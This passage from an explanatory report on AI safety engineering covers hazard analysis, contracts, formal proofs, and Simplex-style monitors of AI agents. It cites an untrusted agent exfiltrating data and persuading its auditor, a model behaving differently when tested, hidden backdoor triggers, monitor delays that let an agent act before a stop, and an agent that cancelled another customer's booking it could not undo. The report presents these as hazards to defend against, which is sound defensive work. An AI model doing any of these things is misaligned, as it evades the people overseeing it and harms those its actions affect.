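Deploying and rolling back are both meant to improve the service, but either can be hazardous in the wrong context, so a rule such as "roll back whenever in doubt" would be unsafe. Each cell becomes a requirement. For example, the agent must not restore a version that cannot read the current records.

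In the fourth step, the analysts look for causal scenarios that explain why an unsafe control action might happen. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes how Google's engineers sort these scenarios by whether the controller behaves wrongly, its feedback is wrong or missing, its action never arrives, or the controlled process doesn't respond as it should. The next table applies these categories to the case where the service keeps losing bookings because no rollback takes effect.

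| Source of the problem | Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The agent sees fewer bookings and puts it down to a public holiday | A fixed rule, outside the agent, triggers a rollback when bookings fall below a set level |
| Feedback | The faulty version confirms bookings without saving them, so the error rate stays at zero | Software compares the number of confirmations with the number of saved bookings every minute |
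| Path of the action | The engineer pauses the agent when she sees an alarm, which also cancels the rollback it has just ordered | Pausing the agent must not cancel a rollback, and the engineer must be able to start one herself |
| Controlled process | The deployment software restores the old code but keeps a setting that the new version changed | A rollback must restore settings too, and staff must practise it |

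The analysis can also produce numerical requirements. Suppose patients make 600 bookings an hour, and it takes 20 minutes to detect a fault, decide what to do and finish a rollback. In that time, a version that loses every booking it handles will lose 200 if it serves all patients, but only 10 if it serves 5% of them. The agent must therefore keep a new version at 5% for longer than 20 minutes before releasing it to more patients.

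Someone could look for the faults in the table's last row by reading the deployment software's code, but nobody can inspect the agent's weights for a tendency to blame public holidays. The requirement for the agent therefore puts a check outside it. Engineers can use STPA to identify which of a learned component's possible mistakes the rest of the system has to withstand, though it does not make the component more predictable.

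Google's engineers found that people usually understand the feedback a system receives less well than the actions it takes. In their example, a program reduced the computing quota of any internal service that seemed to use less than its share. In 2021, the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a quota below what the service needed. It delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but it sent no notice that a change was pending. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

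### Failure mode analysis and fault trees

Two older methods start from failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components and the ways each can fail, then work forwards to the effects. For the booking service, one entry might be that the alarm program crashes, so nobody learns that the new version is faulty. The engineers might respond by adding a second alarm.

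A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event. Engineers identify the failures that could cause it and join them with "and" and "or" to show which combinations are enough. The event "the service loses bookings and nobody notices" requires a faulty deployment and a broken alarm. If one deployment in 50 is faulty and the alarm is broken 1% of the time, and the two are independent, the event happens in one deployment in 5,000.

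Both analyses miss the case in which the faulty version confirms bookings without saving them. The alarm counts error messages, and this version produces none, so the alarm never sounds even though it works perfectly. For faults of this kind, the rate is therefore one deployment in 50. A second alarm of the same design would not sound either. An engineer could add "the alarm does not measure lost bookings" to the fault tree, but she has little reason to think of it when she is looking for broken parts.

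*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) traces the problem to assumptions behind the older methods, including that components act independently, behave the same alone as together, and are not part of feedback loops. It also shows that a calculated failure rate can be far from the truth. A maker of aircraft batteries estimated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. In one of these incidents, the system that should have cleared the smoke didn't work because the battery fault had cut off its power.

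Slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, show unsafe situations and failures as two overlapping areas. In the slides, FMEA covers failures that are not unsafe, STPA covers unsafe situations without a failure, and both fault trees and STPA cover the overlap. This division is too simple, since FMEA also finds dangerous failures, but it explains why engineers might use more than one method. The older methods, FMEA and fault trees, are simple and give a number for questions such as how often a chip will stop during training.

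### What analysts have found in AI systems

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied a scenario where a company lets an AI agent it does not trust work on its secret research code while monitoring models and a human auditor watch the agent. He listed 18 hazards and followed one of them, the agent sending secret data outside the company, through all four steps of STPA. The causes he found include managers who delay a shutdown to meet a deadline, a memory reset that fails without anyone checking, and an auditor whom the agent persuades. Only the failed reset is an ordinary software defect. The scenario came from a published sketch of a safety argument, which was never meant to be complete. Mylius thinks the argument would be stronger if it dealt with these causes, but he accepts that another systematic method might have found them too.

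*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. In one unsafe control action, safety staff stop the agent too late. They may have the right information but lose time getting approval, or the warning may sit in a queue. The public documents mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, so even a stop command that works perfectly could come too late to be useful.

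The researchers combined STPA with two related methods. With one, they reviewed companies' published safety frameworks and found that someone has the authority to widen a deployment, but nobody is named as having the matching authority to narrow it or to pause a system. They stress that companies may have assigned these roles privately. They used the other method to look for gradual decline when nothing has failed. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to check whether the code fits the explanation, and so becomes less independent than the company believes.

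All this comes from public documents about how companies intend to work, and Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of the problems occur in practice. They rejected FMEA and fault trees because of how those methods work, without trying them on the same agent.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA to derive rules that software can enforce. In their example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells a colleague why. From the analysis, the researchers derived a requirement that emails must not contain private information without permission. They then turned this into a precise rule that no email may contain details of an event its recipient is not attending. Software outside the agent would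 check every tool call against the rule.

They then built a formal model of the tools and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent and none when they were applied. This search covered only the model, not a running agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a tool marks the appointment's title as public, the software will let it through. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent. They argue that a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements, which is close to Byrnes's view.

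Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, studied a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from mistimed actions or from people misreading what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. They applied STPA to the interaction with users and a second method to technical and procedural deviations, so the study does not show which method finds more hazards.

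### What it costs, and whether it beats the alternatives

The work grows with the number of control actions. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions. With four types of unsafe control action for each, and four scenarios for each of those, analysts must write and keep up to date 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. The growth in this example is proportional, at 16 scenarios per control action, although the paper calls it potentially exponential. Keeping the analysis up to date is still a heavy burden when the system changes every week.

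Google's experience suggests that the effort can be moderate. Mylius cites a pilot there in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. According to the USENIX article, later analyses each took engineer-weeks and together found hundreds of scenarios. Google's own staff made these judgements, and preventable incidents are easier to recognise in hindsight.

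Language models can make the lists much cheaper to produce. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 losses to 20 groups of people. The model then proposed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under two dollars, and with human supervision they merged these into 50. Some were useful and unexpected, such as recommending trails during dangerous conditions, but others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, were missing features rather than hazards. The researchers designed remedies for only three of the 50, which suggests that deciding which hazards matter now takes the most effort.

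A language model that helps with the analysis becomes another component that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of such a tool. The hazards included unlogged calls to the model, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues, who used language models to suggest scenarios, warn that the suggestions can skew which scenarios the analysts consider.

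Human analysts vary too, and two teams with the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports that a stricter procedure for STPA's fourth step made results more repeatable and often exposed unknown flaws, though it takes longer to teach.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Withholding a known accident from the analysts is a good way to test a method, but the claim comes from STPA's own developers. Mylius, Carlucci and Doshi, with their colleagues, did not run such a comparison for AI. An AI company could run one with its own incident records. It would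 give two teams equal time and the same descriptions of services as they stood before unpublished faults. One team would use STPA, and the other would use FMEA or fault trees. The company would then count the faults each team anticipated and the false alarms it raised.

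## Specifying interfaces so that guarantees combine

A hazard analysis gives engineers requirements for individual parts, such as the rule that pausing the hospital's booking agent must not cancel a rollback. Different teams then build the parts, and each team has to know what it can rely on the other parts to do. How much a team has to know depends on how the designers divided the system.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program produces every rotation of each line of text by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. For example, "Safety of machines" also appears as "machines Safety of", so a reader can find it under M.

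The usual design followed the order of the work, with separate modules (pieces of work each assigned to one person or group) for reading, rotating, sorting and printing the lines. Every module used the same tables in memory, so a programmer who changed how the tables stored characters had to change every module. In the alternative design, one module only stored lines. Other modules could get the third character of the second word of line 7 from it without relying on how that character was stored, so a programmer who changed the storage had to change only that one module.

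Parnas concluded that designers should first list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each module to hide one of them from the rest, an approach called information hiding. An interface that guarantees more than its users need restricts how the module can be built, with no benefit. Parnas found this mistake in his own design, which required the rotating module to return its results in a fixed order that the other modules did not need. This ruled out a version that produced the rotations already sorted.

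His main evidence was one program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, though he reported that the same approach had also worked for a translator for a programming notation. He thought the second indexing design was easier to understand and called this a subjective judgement, but anyone can count the modules that each change affects.

Frontier AI systems mostly follow the design he advised against, with a team for each stage of processing. The data pipeline, the training code, the harness and the monitors may all depend on the layout of tool calls. In the earlier example of the filter that stopped catching harmful requests, the filter and the monitor both used the model's raw harm score, although its scale was likely to change with retraining. If the model's owners had hidden the scale and offered only a yes or no answer to "should we block this?", they would have been responsible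 for resetting the threshold. Information hiding is less effective for the layout of tool calls, because the model's weights also depend on it and nobody can change the layout by rewriting one module.

### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract states what a component assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. To calculate with contracts, engineers treat both halves as sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete record of what happens at the interfaces, such as every command sent and run in a day. In a contract C = (A, G), A contains the behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component needs, and G contains those in which the component keeps its promise. If M is the set of behaviours that the component can take part in, it satisfies the contract when

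M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In words, any behaviour the component allows must meet the guarantee if it meets the assumption. When the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the component. A careless or cynical supplier can exploit this, because any component satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds. A reviewer should therefore read the assumption as critically as the guarantee.

Since behaviours outside A don't matter, engineers can add them all to G without changing which components satisfy the contract. This gives the saturated form, whose guarantee is G ∪ ¬A, meaning "either the promise holds or the assumption has failed". A component M satisfies a saturated contract exactly when M ⊆ G, where G is now the enlarged guarantee.

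One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. For saturated contracts, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes this as substitutability, because a component built to the refining contract can replace one built to the original.

Refinement is stricter than improvement as AI developers usually measure it. In the earlier example of three classifiers that vote, the improved classifier was better on average but failed on cases that the old version got right, so it was not a refinement. Retraining a model almost always fixes some errors and introduces others, so a higher benchmark score does not show that the new model can safely replace the old one.

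Composition gives the contract of two components joined together. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, give the theory a book-length treatment, and Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, state the rule for saturated contracts as

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined system satisfies both guarantees. Its surroundings must meet both assumptions, except where one component already meets the other's assumption. The last part of the formula handles that exception by adding to the combined assumption every behaviour that breaks a guarantee. This is harmless because such behaviours cannot occur while both components satisfy their contracts. The same rule works for any finite number of components, as *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked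 Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) sets out.

Incer and colleagues also note that composition respects refinement. If a team replaces its component with one that meets a refined contract, the whole system still meets its old contract, and nobody has to test the new component with every other one. Spera's counterexample refutes only unconditional guarantees, so it does not contradict this.

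### A model, a checker and an executor

Suppose a hospital lets a model organize its stored files. The model proposes commands, a checker forwards only those on a fixed list, and an executor runs what it receives. The list allows copying a file, archiving a file and publishing a folder.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Checker | Nothing | Every command it forwards is on the list |
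| Executor | Every command it receives is on the list | It runs exactly the commands it receives |

In saturated form, the executor's guarantee becomes "it runs exactly what it receives, or it has received an unlisted command". The checker's guarantee rules out the second possibility. The executor therefore runs exactly what the checker forwarded, so every command it runs is on the list.

To find what this pair assumes, the formula starts with the behaviours that meet both assumptions, which are those in which the executor receives only listed commands. It then adds every behaviour that breaks a guarantee, including all those in which the checker forwards an unlisted command. Together these cover every possible behaviour, so the pair assumes nothing about its surroundings.

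The model's contract assumes and promises nothing, so composing it with another contract leaves that contract unchanged. The guarantee therefore holds for any model, including one that is badly trained or trying to cause damage.

An engineer can also work backwards from a requirement to the contract for a missing part. Given the executor and the requirement that only listed commands run, the engineer can compute the quotient, which is the least demanding contract that the missing checker could have. Here, theQuotient requires the checker never to forward an unlisted command. A company could send that contract to an outside supplier and know that any checker that meets it will satisfy the requirement when combined with the executor.

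All this depends on the executor receiving exactly what the checker forwards. If the model can write directly to the executor's queue, the executor may run unlisted commands even if the checker meets its contract. The model must also be unable to edit the list. The next section covers the isolation that enforces these conditions.

Several things people might want do not follow from the contracts:

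- The model may choose the wrong command. Archiving a file is on the list, but the file might belong to a patient who is in surgery.
- Listed commands may do harm together. The model could copy a medical record into a folder and then publish the folder.
- The system may do no work. A checker that forwards nothing satisfies its contract perfectly.
- A listed command may be broader than it looks. If someone adds "run the test program" to the list, and the model can edit the test program, that one command lets the model run any code it likes.

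Engineers can deal with some of these by strengthening the checker. It could keep a history of commands and refuse to publish any folder that contains a medical record, but it would then need a way to identify medical records. It could use file labels, in which case the guarantee assumes the labels are correct, or a second model, which would make the checker a learned component. A guarantee that the first model archives the right files would have to come from the model itself. Nobody can prove that the model always does this, so engineers have to measure how often it does.

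### Guarantees that sometimes fail

Suppose that in at most 1% of sessions the model archives a wrong file, and that in at most 2% the learned checker mistakes a medical record for something else. The chance that at least one of these happens is the sum of the two chances minus the chance that both happen, so it is at most 3%. In general, if two guarantees fail with probability at most e₁ and e₂, both hold with probability at least

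1 − e₁ − e₂.

This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. If they are, both guarantees hold in at least 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.02%, of sessions, so assuming independence would barely improve the bound. The bound becomes useless when there are many chances to fail. For 1,000 commands that each go wrong with probability 0.1%, it gives 1 − 1,000 × 0.001, or zero. Even with independent failures, the whole sequence would succeed only about 37% of the time.

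A failure rate is only meaningful for a particular mix of inputs. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) includes the probabilities of the inputs in the contract. A customer can then ask a supplier for a component that meets its guarantee in 90% of runs if the inputs follow a stated distribution. If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities β₁ and β₂, both do so with probability at least β₁ × β₂, but only if their random inputs are separate and neither component controls the other's.

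The hospital's system breaks the second condition, because the model decides what the learned checker sees. Delahaye and Caillaud's remedy is to stop treating that input as random, so the checker must keep its guarantee whatever the model sends. A short program that compares a command with a list can do this, but a learned checker usually can't.

The addition rule fails in a similar way if someone uses an error rate measured under different conditions. Suppose a test runs the learned checker on 10,000 files, of which ten are scanned handwritten notes. The checker misjudges five of these notes and nothing else, so its error rate is 0.05%. In the live service, 20% of the files that the model wants to publish are handwritten notes. If the checker still misjudges half of the notes and nothing else, its error rate is 10%, 200 times the measured rate. The checker has not changed and the test was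 accurate for the files it contained, but the live service has a different mix of files.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why this gap may open after release. A system's success can change its surroundings, as when human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. Attackers search for inputs that make a system fail. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

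### What proof has achieved for ordinary code

When a component is ordinary code, engineers can sometimes replace the measured rate with a proof. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which messages it can exchange). Its developers wrote a mathematical specification of the kernel and proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, verified every step.

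Later proofs covered security and, for some processors, the translation into machine code. One of the security properties is integrity, which means that a program cannot change data outside its permissions. If program A's only right is to send messages to program B, then whatever code A runs, it can change nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and the status of B's thread. The hospital's checker and executor need this kind of protection from the model.

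Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, used 200,000 lines of proof to verify 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years in total, including time spent on new research and tools. At that rate, a 500,000-line harness would take nearly 1,700 person-years, and its code would change long before the verification was finished.

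Like any contract, the proof has assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including that the hardware works, that a few hundred lines of low-level assembly code are correct, and that the boot code has started the kernel properly. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so a program's running time might still reveal information to another program. The proofs also assume that devices that can write to memory without going through the main processor are absent or behave correctly. This assumption would need special care on an AI server, where accelerator chips usually move data this way.

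The seL4 project states that no functional correctness defect has appeared in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in every class of unverified kernel code. The claim comes from the developers, but the code is open, so others could have contradicted it. The developers still test verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes what they meant. A proof provides verification in the sense used earlier, but people still have to do the validation.

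DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried similar methods on whole vehicles in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional hackers first spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and seized control of a quadcopter in flight.

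Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and, after 16 months, handed over a version with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They rewrote much of it in a language designed to prevent memory errors, and one of their tools used assume-guarantee contracts to verify properties of the whole system from those of its parts. They proved that the software was free of memory errors and that it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. Unlike the hospital's checker, their proofs also guaranteed useful work, because they showed that the software would eventually act on every valid message that reached it.

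The hackers had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in. The rules excluded physical and hardware attacks. The rebuilt quadcopter had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a planned route. The test covered only the attacks the hackers tried, whereas the proofs cover all inputs within their assumptions.

The programme later used an arrangement much like the hospital's. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, engineers put the camera software and its drivers in a separate compartment and assumed that attackers might control it. Only one small trusted component could pass commands to the flight computer, and it passed only those with valid credentials. seL4 blocked every other route. In February 2017, a Boeing helicopter with this design flew under attack from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. The attack compromised some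 subsystems but did not affect flight safety. Boeing's own engineers did most of the conversion, so the method doesn't require a team of proof experts for every product.

According to the article, the tools did not prove the security of the whole system, and the approach suits properties that the architecture alone can enforce. For an AI agent, these include which files it can read and which computers it can reach. No arrangement of compartments can guarantee that the agent writes a good program, because that depends on the content of its work.

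These costs all date from before language models could write proofs, so they are a poor guide to what the same work would cost in 2026. Proof-writing suits an untrusted model because the proof assistant accepts correct proofs and rejects faulty ones, no matter who or what wrote them. The developers of seL4 describe checking as an easy problem for computers, and writing proofs has been the laborious part. But the proof assistant doesn't check that the specification describes the right behavior, so a model that writes both the specification and the proof can correctly prove that the software does the wrong thing. As proofs become cheaper, people will have to put more of their effort into the specifications and the assumptions.

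### Proofs about an AI's effects on the world

Skalse and colleagues want to extend proof from the code around an AI to the AI's effects on the world. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including uncertainties that nobody can assign a probability to. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and others can inspect this proof.

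Suppose an AI sets insulin doses. The world model would contain equations for how a dose changes blood sugar, with a range of values to cover different patients. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to prove this for every patient in the range. This is a large-scale assume-guarantee contract, in which the world model is A, the specification is G, and the verifier proves that M ∩ A ⊆ G.

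They argue for such an effort because testing can find faults but cannot rule them out. OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A saboteur could even give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Bridges, however, have become much safer through better theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the figure eventually fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes a good case for theory, but the world model for a general assistant would have to predict people, whereas bridge engineers have to predict steel, wind and traffic.

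The paper is a position paper that argues for a research programme rather than reporting a finished system. The main objection concerns the assumptions. Segerie and Gédéon, two AI safety researchers who propose an alternative discussed below, point out that a formal proof gives little assurance unless its model of reality is very detailed and extremely accurate. If a patient takes up running and the equations leave out exercise, the patient is in danger even though the proof is valid. Similarly, the software on the Airbus at Warsaw correctly followed a mistaken definition of landing.

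The specification can also be wrong. Skalse and colleagues argue that AI is dangerous partly because people cannot formalise a complex task without leaving a gap between what they write and what they mean, yet their own remedy requires people to formalise safety. They can reply that defining a few unacceptable effects is easier than defining the whole task. That reply is convincing for blood sugar but less so for an AI with open-ended work, for the reasons Byrnes gave about specifying general behaviour.

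Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), applies part of this idea. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) describes its aim as building software in which people can precisely specify many kinds of systems. An AI would design a system, and the software would verify that the design meets the specification. The AI can remain a black box, like the model in the hospital, because the proof is about the design it produces.

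By November 2025, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, had changed the plan. Many teams had been designing mathematical languages for describing systems. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics that is well suited to questions about how things combine. One researcher was supposed to merge all these languages, which the blog's author thought would be a huge job. Dalrymple cut all but a few teams from the main project and left the others free to pursue their own work. Three parts remained:

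- a software infrastructure for programming with ideas from category theory
- a general theory of how to build systems out of smaller parts
- example applications.

The researchers responsible for the theory were to produce a 300-page account of it by September 2026. The blog's author helped develop some of the mathematics but does not work on the project, and he apologised in advance for any errors. If his account is right, the programme itself had many sound components but too little capacity to integrate them. A shared language would help engineers combine descriptions of systems but would not make those descriptions true, so the objection to guaranteed safe AI applies here too.

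### Building AI from parts that people can read

Others would rather change how developers build the AI. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), an essay for the AI company Conjecture, proposes treating AI as software that people develop, test and maintain. Cognitive software here means instructions that someone could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but that ordinary code cannot yet express.

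They compare AI development with work on Oracle's database, as one programmer described it. The database has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, and after each change the engineers run millions of tests, which takes days. They argue that AI developers are worse off because their evaluations can't do what Oracle's tests do, which is check one small part of the code, or one specific case, by itself. Nobody knows how to test the parts of a neural network this way, and a change that improves one evaluation often worsens another, with no way to predict which. In most engineering, a lack of understanding eventually stops a product from growing. But AI developers can get more capability just by adding data and computing power, so nothing forces them to understand what they have built.

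This is a persuasive description of the problem, and it agrees with what Sculley and colleagues wrote about entanglement. The case for the remedy is weaker because it relies mainly on analogy. Leahy and Alfour define cognitive software as tasks that nobody can yet formalise, and it is hard to write a contract for such a task. Splitting the work into ten steps does let engineers inspect the results between steps. But if a language model performs each step and succeeds 99% of the time, the addition rule guarantees only a 90% success rate for the whole. The Oracle story is also mixed evidence, since the company still sells the database.

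Segerie and Gédéon propose an approach they call constructability, in which a language model would write the new AI as readable code. The model would propose each feature or correction as a separate change, and people and other models would review it before it became part of the program. Where plain code is too hard to write, the program could use very small neural networks, each trained for one narrow task. They ask for transparency rather than proof because they expect readable code to be far easier to produce than a proof about it.

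Their prototype recognised one type of flower in photographs. Small networks detected petals, flower centres, leaves and stems, and another network of only 25 parameters combined the results. The program was right 76% of the time on a set in which half the pictures showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%. An ordinary network with 1,000 parameters, trained on the whole task, scored 92%, so the readable version made three times as many mistakes. The researchers also had to sort the image pieces used for training by hand, because the models they tried were unreliable at it.

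Another result is more encouraging for composition. Replacing the petal detector with one trained separately on slightly different data did not noticeably reduce accuracy. In most neural networks, nobody could identify a petal detector to replace. But the result comes from one swap in one small program, and keeping accuracy about the same is a weaker condition than refinement.

Whether the approach can work depends on how far general, human-like performance requires large networks in which everything connects to everything, a question Segerie and Gédéon raise themselves. In favour of readable code, they cite the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points between versions 1 and 10 while staying at about 14,000 lines. But in version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to judge positions because it played better than their handwritten rules.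 This suggests that readable code falls behind learned components even in chess, where the rules of the game are fixed and programmers had decades to write down what they knew.

Even readable code can be too long for one person to read. Segerie and Gédéon compare the task to macOS, Apple's computer operating system, which they put at 100 million lines. AI models would have to do most of the reviewing, and someone would have to check their work. Segerie and Gédéon call their proposal armchair reasoning and consider the argument for its safety a bit weaker than the argument for its feasibility. They would still need a powerful AI trained in the ordinary way to write the code, and they would keep it confined in a laboratory because nobody could guarantee that it was safe.

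## Isolating components and monitoring them at run time

The contracts for the hospital's file system hold only if the model has to go through the checker to reach the executor. Engineers have to build a barrier that blocks every other route. Because they can prove so little about what the model will do, they also have to limit the damage it can do through the routes it is allowed to use.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its current task needs. Suppose an agent maintains the booking systems of 40 clinics, one at a time. If its password opens all 40, one bad command can damage every clinic's bookings. If the harness instead gives it a password that opens one clinic's system and expires after an hour, the same command can damage only that clinic's bookings, though the agent is no less likely to make the mistake.

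A failure domain is a set of components that one fault can disable together. If 40 clinics depend on one server that is down 0.1% of the time, they all lose service whenever it fails. If the clinics are split among four such servers that fail independently, at least one server is down about 0.4% of the time, but all four are almost never down together. Engineers often accept more small failures to avoid a large one. They can easily lose this separation by accident. If all four servers use the same login service, a fault in that service still stops every clinic.

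The trusted core, or trusted computing base, is everything that must work correctly for a safety guarantee to hold. Engineers keep it small so that they can check it thoroughly, as seL4's developers did.

A safe fallback is a state that the system can enter quickly and stay in without causing harm. A train's fallback can be to stop, but an aircraft in flight needs another way to keep flying.

### The Simplex pattern

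Control engineers combine these ideas in the Simplex architecture, which lets a machine use a controller that nobody can verify. This complex controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks whether the machine is about to enter a state it can't recover from. If it is, the monitor hands control to a simple baseline controller. Mehmood et al. (2021) explain that in the original design, the trusted core contains the monitor and the baseline controller but not the complex one.

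*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Engineers have verified a slow program, Bubble Sort, but not a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then check that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort may need 499,500. The final result is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, including a person.

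It may be impossible to tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the machine unstable and accept the rest, even though some may be incorrect.

A cart heading towards a wall shows how a monitor can apply this rule. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the cart's speed, b the deceleration of its brakes, a the greatest acceleration the complex controller can order, and T the time between checks. The monitor can leave the complex controller in charge until the next check if

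d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms add up to the furthest the cart can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 8 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second every second, the cart can stop in 8 metres. But if the monitor checks every half second and the complex controller can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the baseline controller has to take over when the wall is 14.4 metres away. Checking every tenth of a second reduces this to 9.2 metres, so a faster monitor lets the complex controller stay in control closer to the wall. The monitor has to trigger the switch before any harm occurs, because a cart 5 metres from the wall at this speed can no longer stop in time.

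Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex components cannot corrupt the simple one or the software that connects them, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System*, from the University of Illinois, addresses the first requirement by running normal and secure software in separate environments on a multi-core processor. This protects the secure software from faults in the normal software, but if both run on one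 chip, a chip failure can still stop both.

Another approach is to have several teams write different versions of the same program, so that a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the others. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of an earlier paper by Sha, reports that dividing resources this way can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. Sha found that a simple, reliable core mattered more than the degree of diversity.

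A verified baseline controller can be hard to build, so Mehmood et al. propose a variant in which neither controller has to be trusted. For the cart, the baseline controller would keep supplying sequences of braking commands, and the monitor would check whether each sequence stops the cart in time. If it does, the monitor stores it and lets the complex controller act. If a later sequence fails the check, the monitor runs the stored one. The monitor still has to be trusted, and it now depends on an accurate model of how the cart moves.

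In the traditional pattern, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) found relatively little work on returning control to the complex controller.

### Where an AI agent lacks a safe region or a fallback

Simplex needs a safe region that the monitor can measure and a fallback that works from anywhere inside it. Some tasks for AI agents come close to meeting these requirements. If the hospital keeps a complete backup of its bookings, the earlier check that compares confirmations with saved bookings can also trigger a restore. Recovery depends on the backup staying intact, so the agent must not have permission to change the backup.

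Other actions can't be undone. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case from Australia in which a man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another customer's reservation and could not reverse this when he told it to. A monitor has to intervene before such an action, and a simple measurement such as speed can't show whether the action is acceptable. A rule that agents may cancel only their own users' reservations would have been enough here, but deciding whether an email reveals a secret may take another learned component.

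Engineers of self-driving cars have a similar difficulty. A driver-assistance system designed for motorways in daylight and good weather has to detect when it is outside those conditions. The National Academies point out that a learned component used to detect fog, for example, will also make mistakes. Developers can test a detector for unfamiliar objects on examples they already have, but they can't know before release whether those examples resemble the objects it will encounter.

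The usual fallback for an agent is to stop it, which can be unsafe halfway through a database change, as in the hazard analysis of the booking service. Sorting has Bubble Sort as a simple, slower fallback, but writing software and answering medical questions have no equivalent, so the fallback usually abandons the task instead of finishing it more slowly. Engineers could borrow from the variant by Mehmood et al. and require the agent to supply an undo procedure before each risky step. The harness would test the procedure on a copy of the data and refuse the step if the procedure failed. This would help with database changes but not with emails, which the agent can't undo once they are sent.

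### How much of the system is AI

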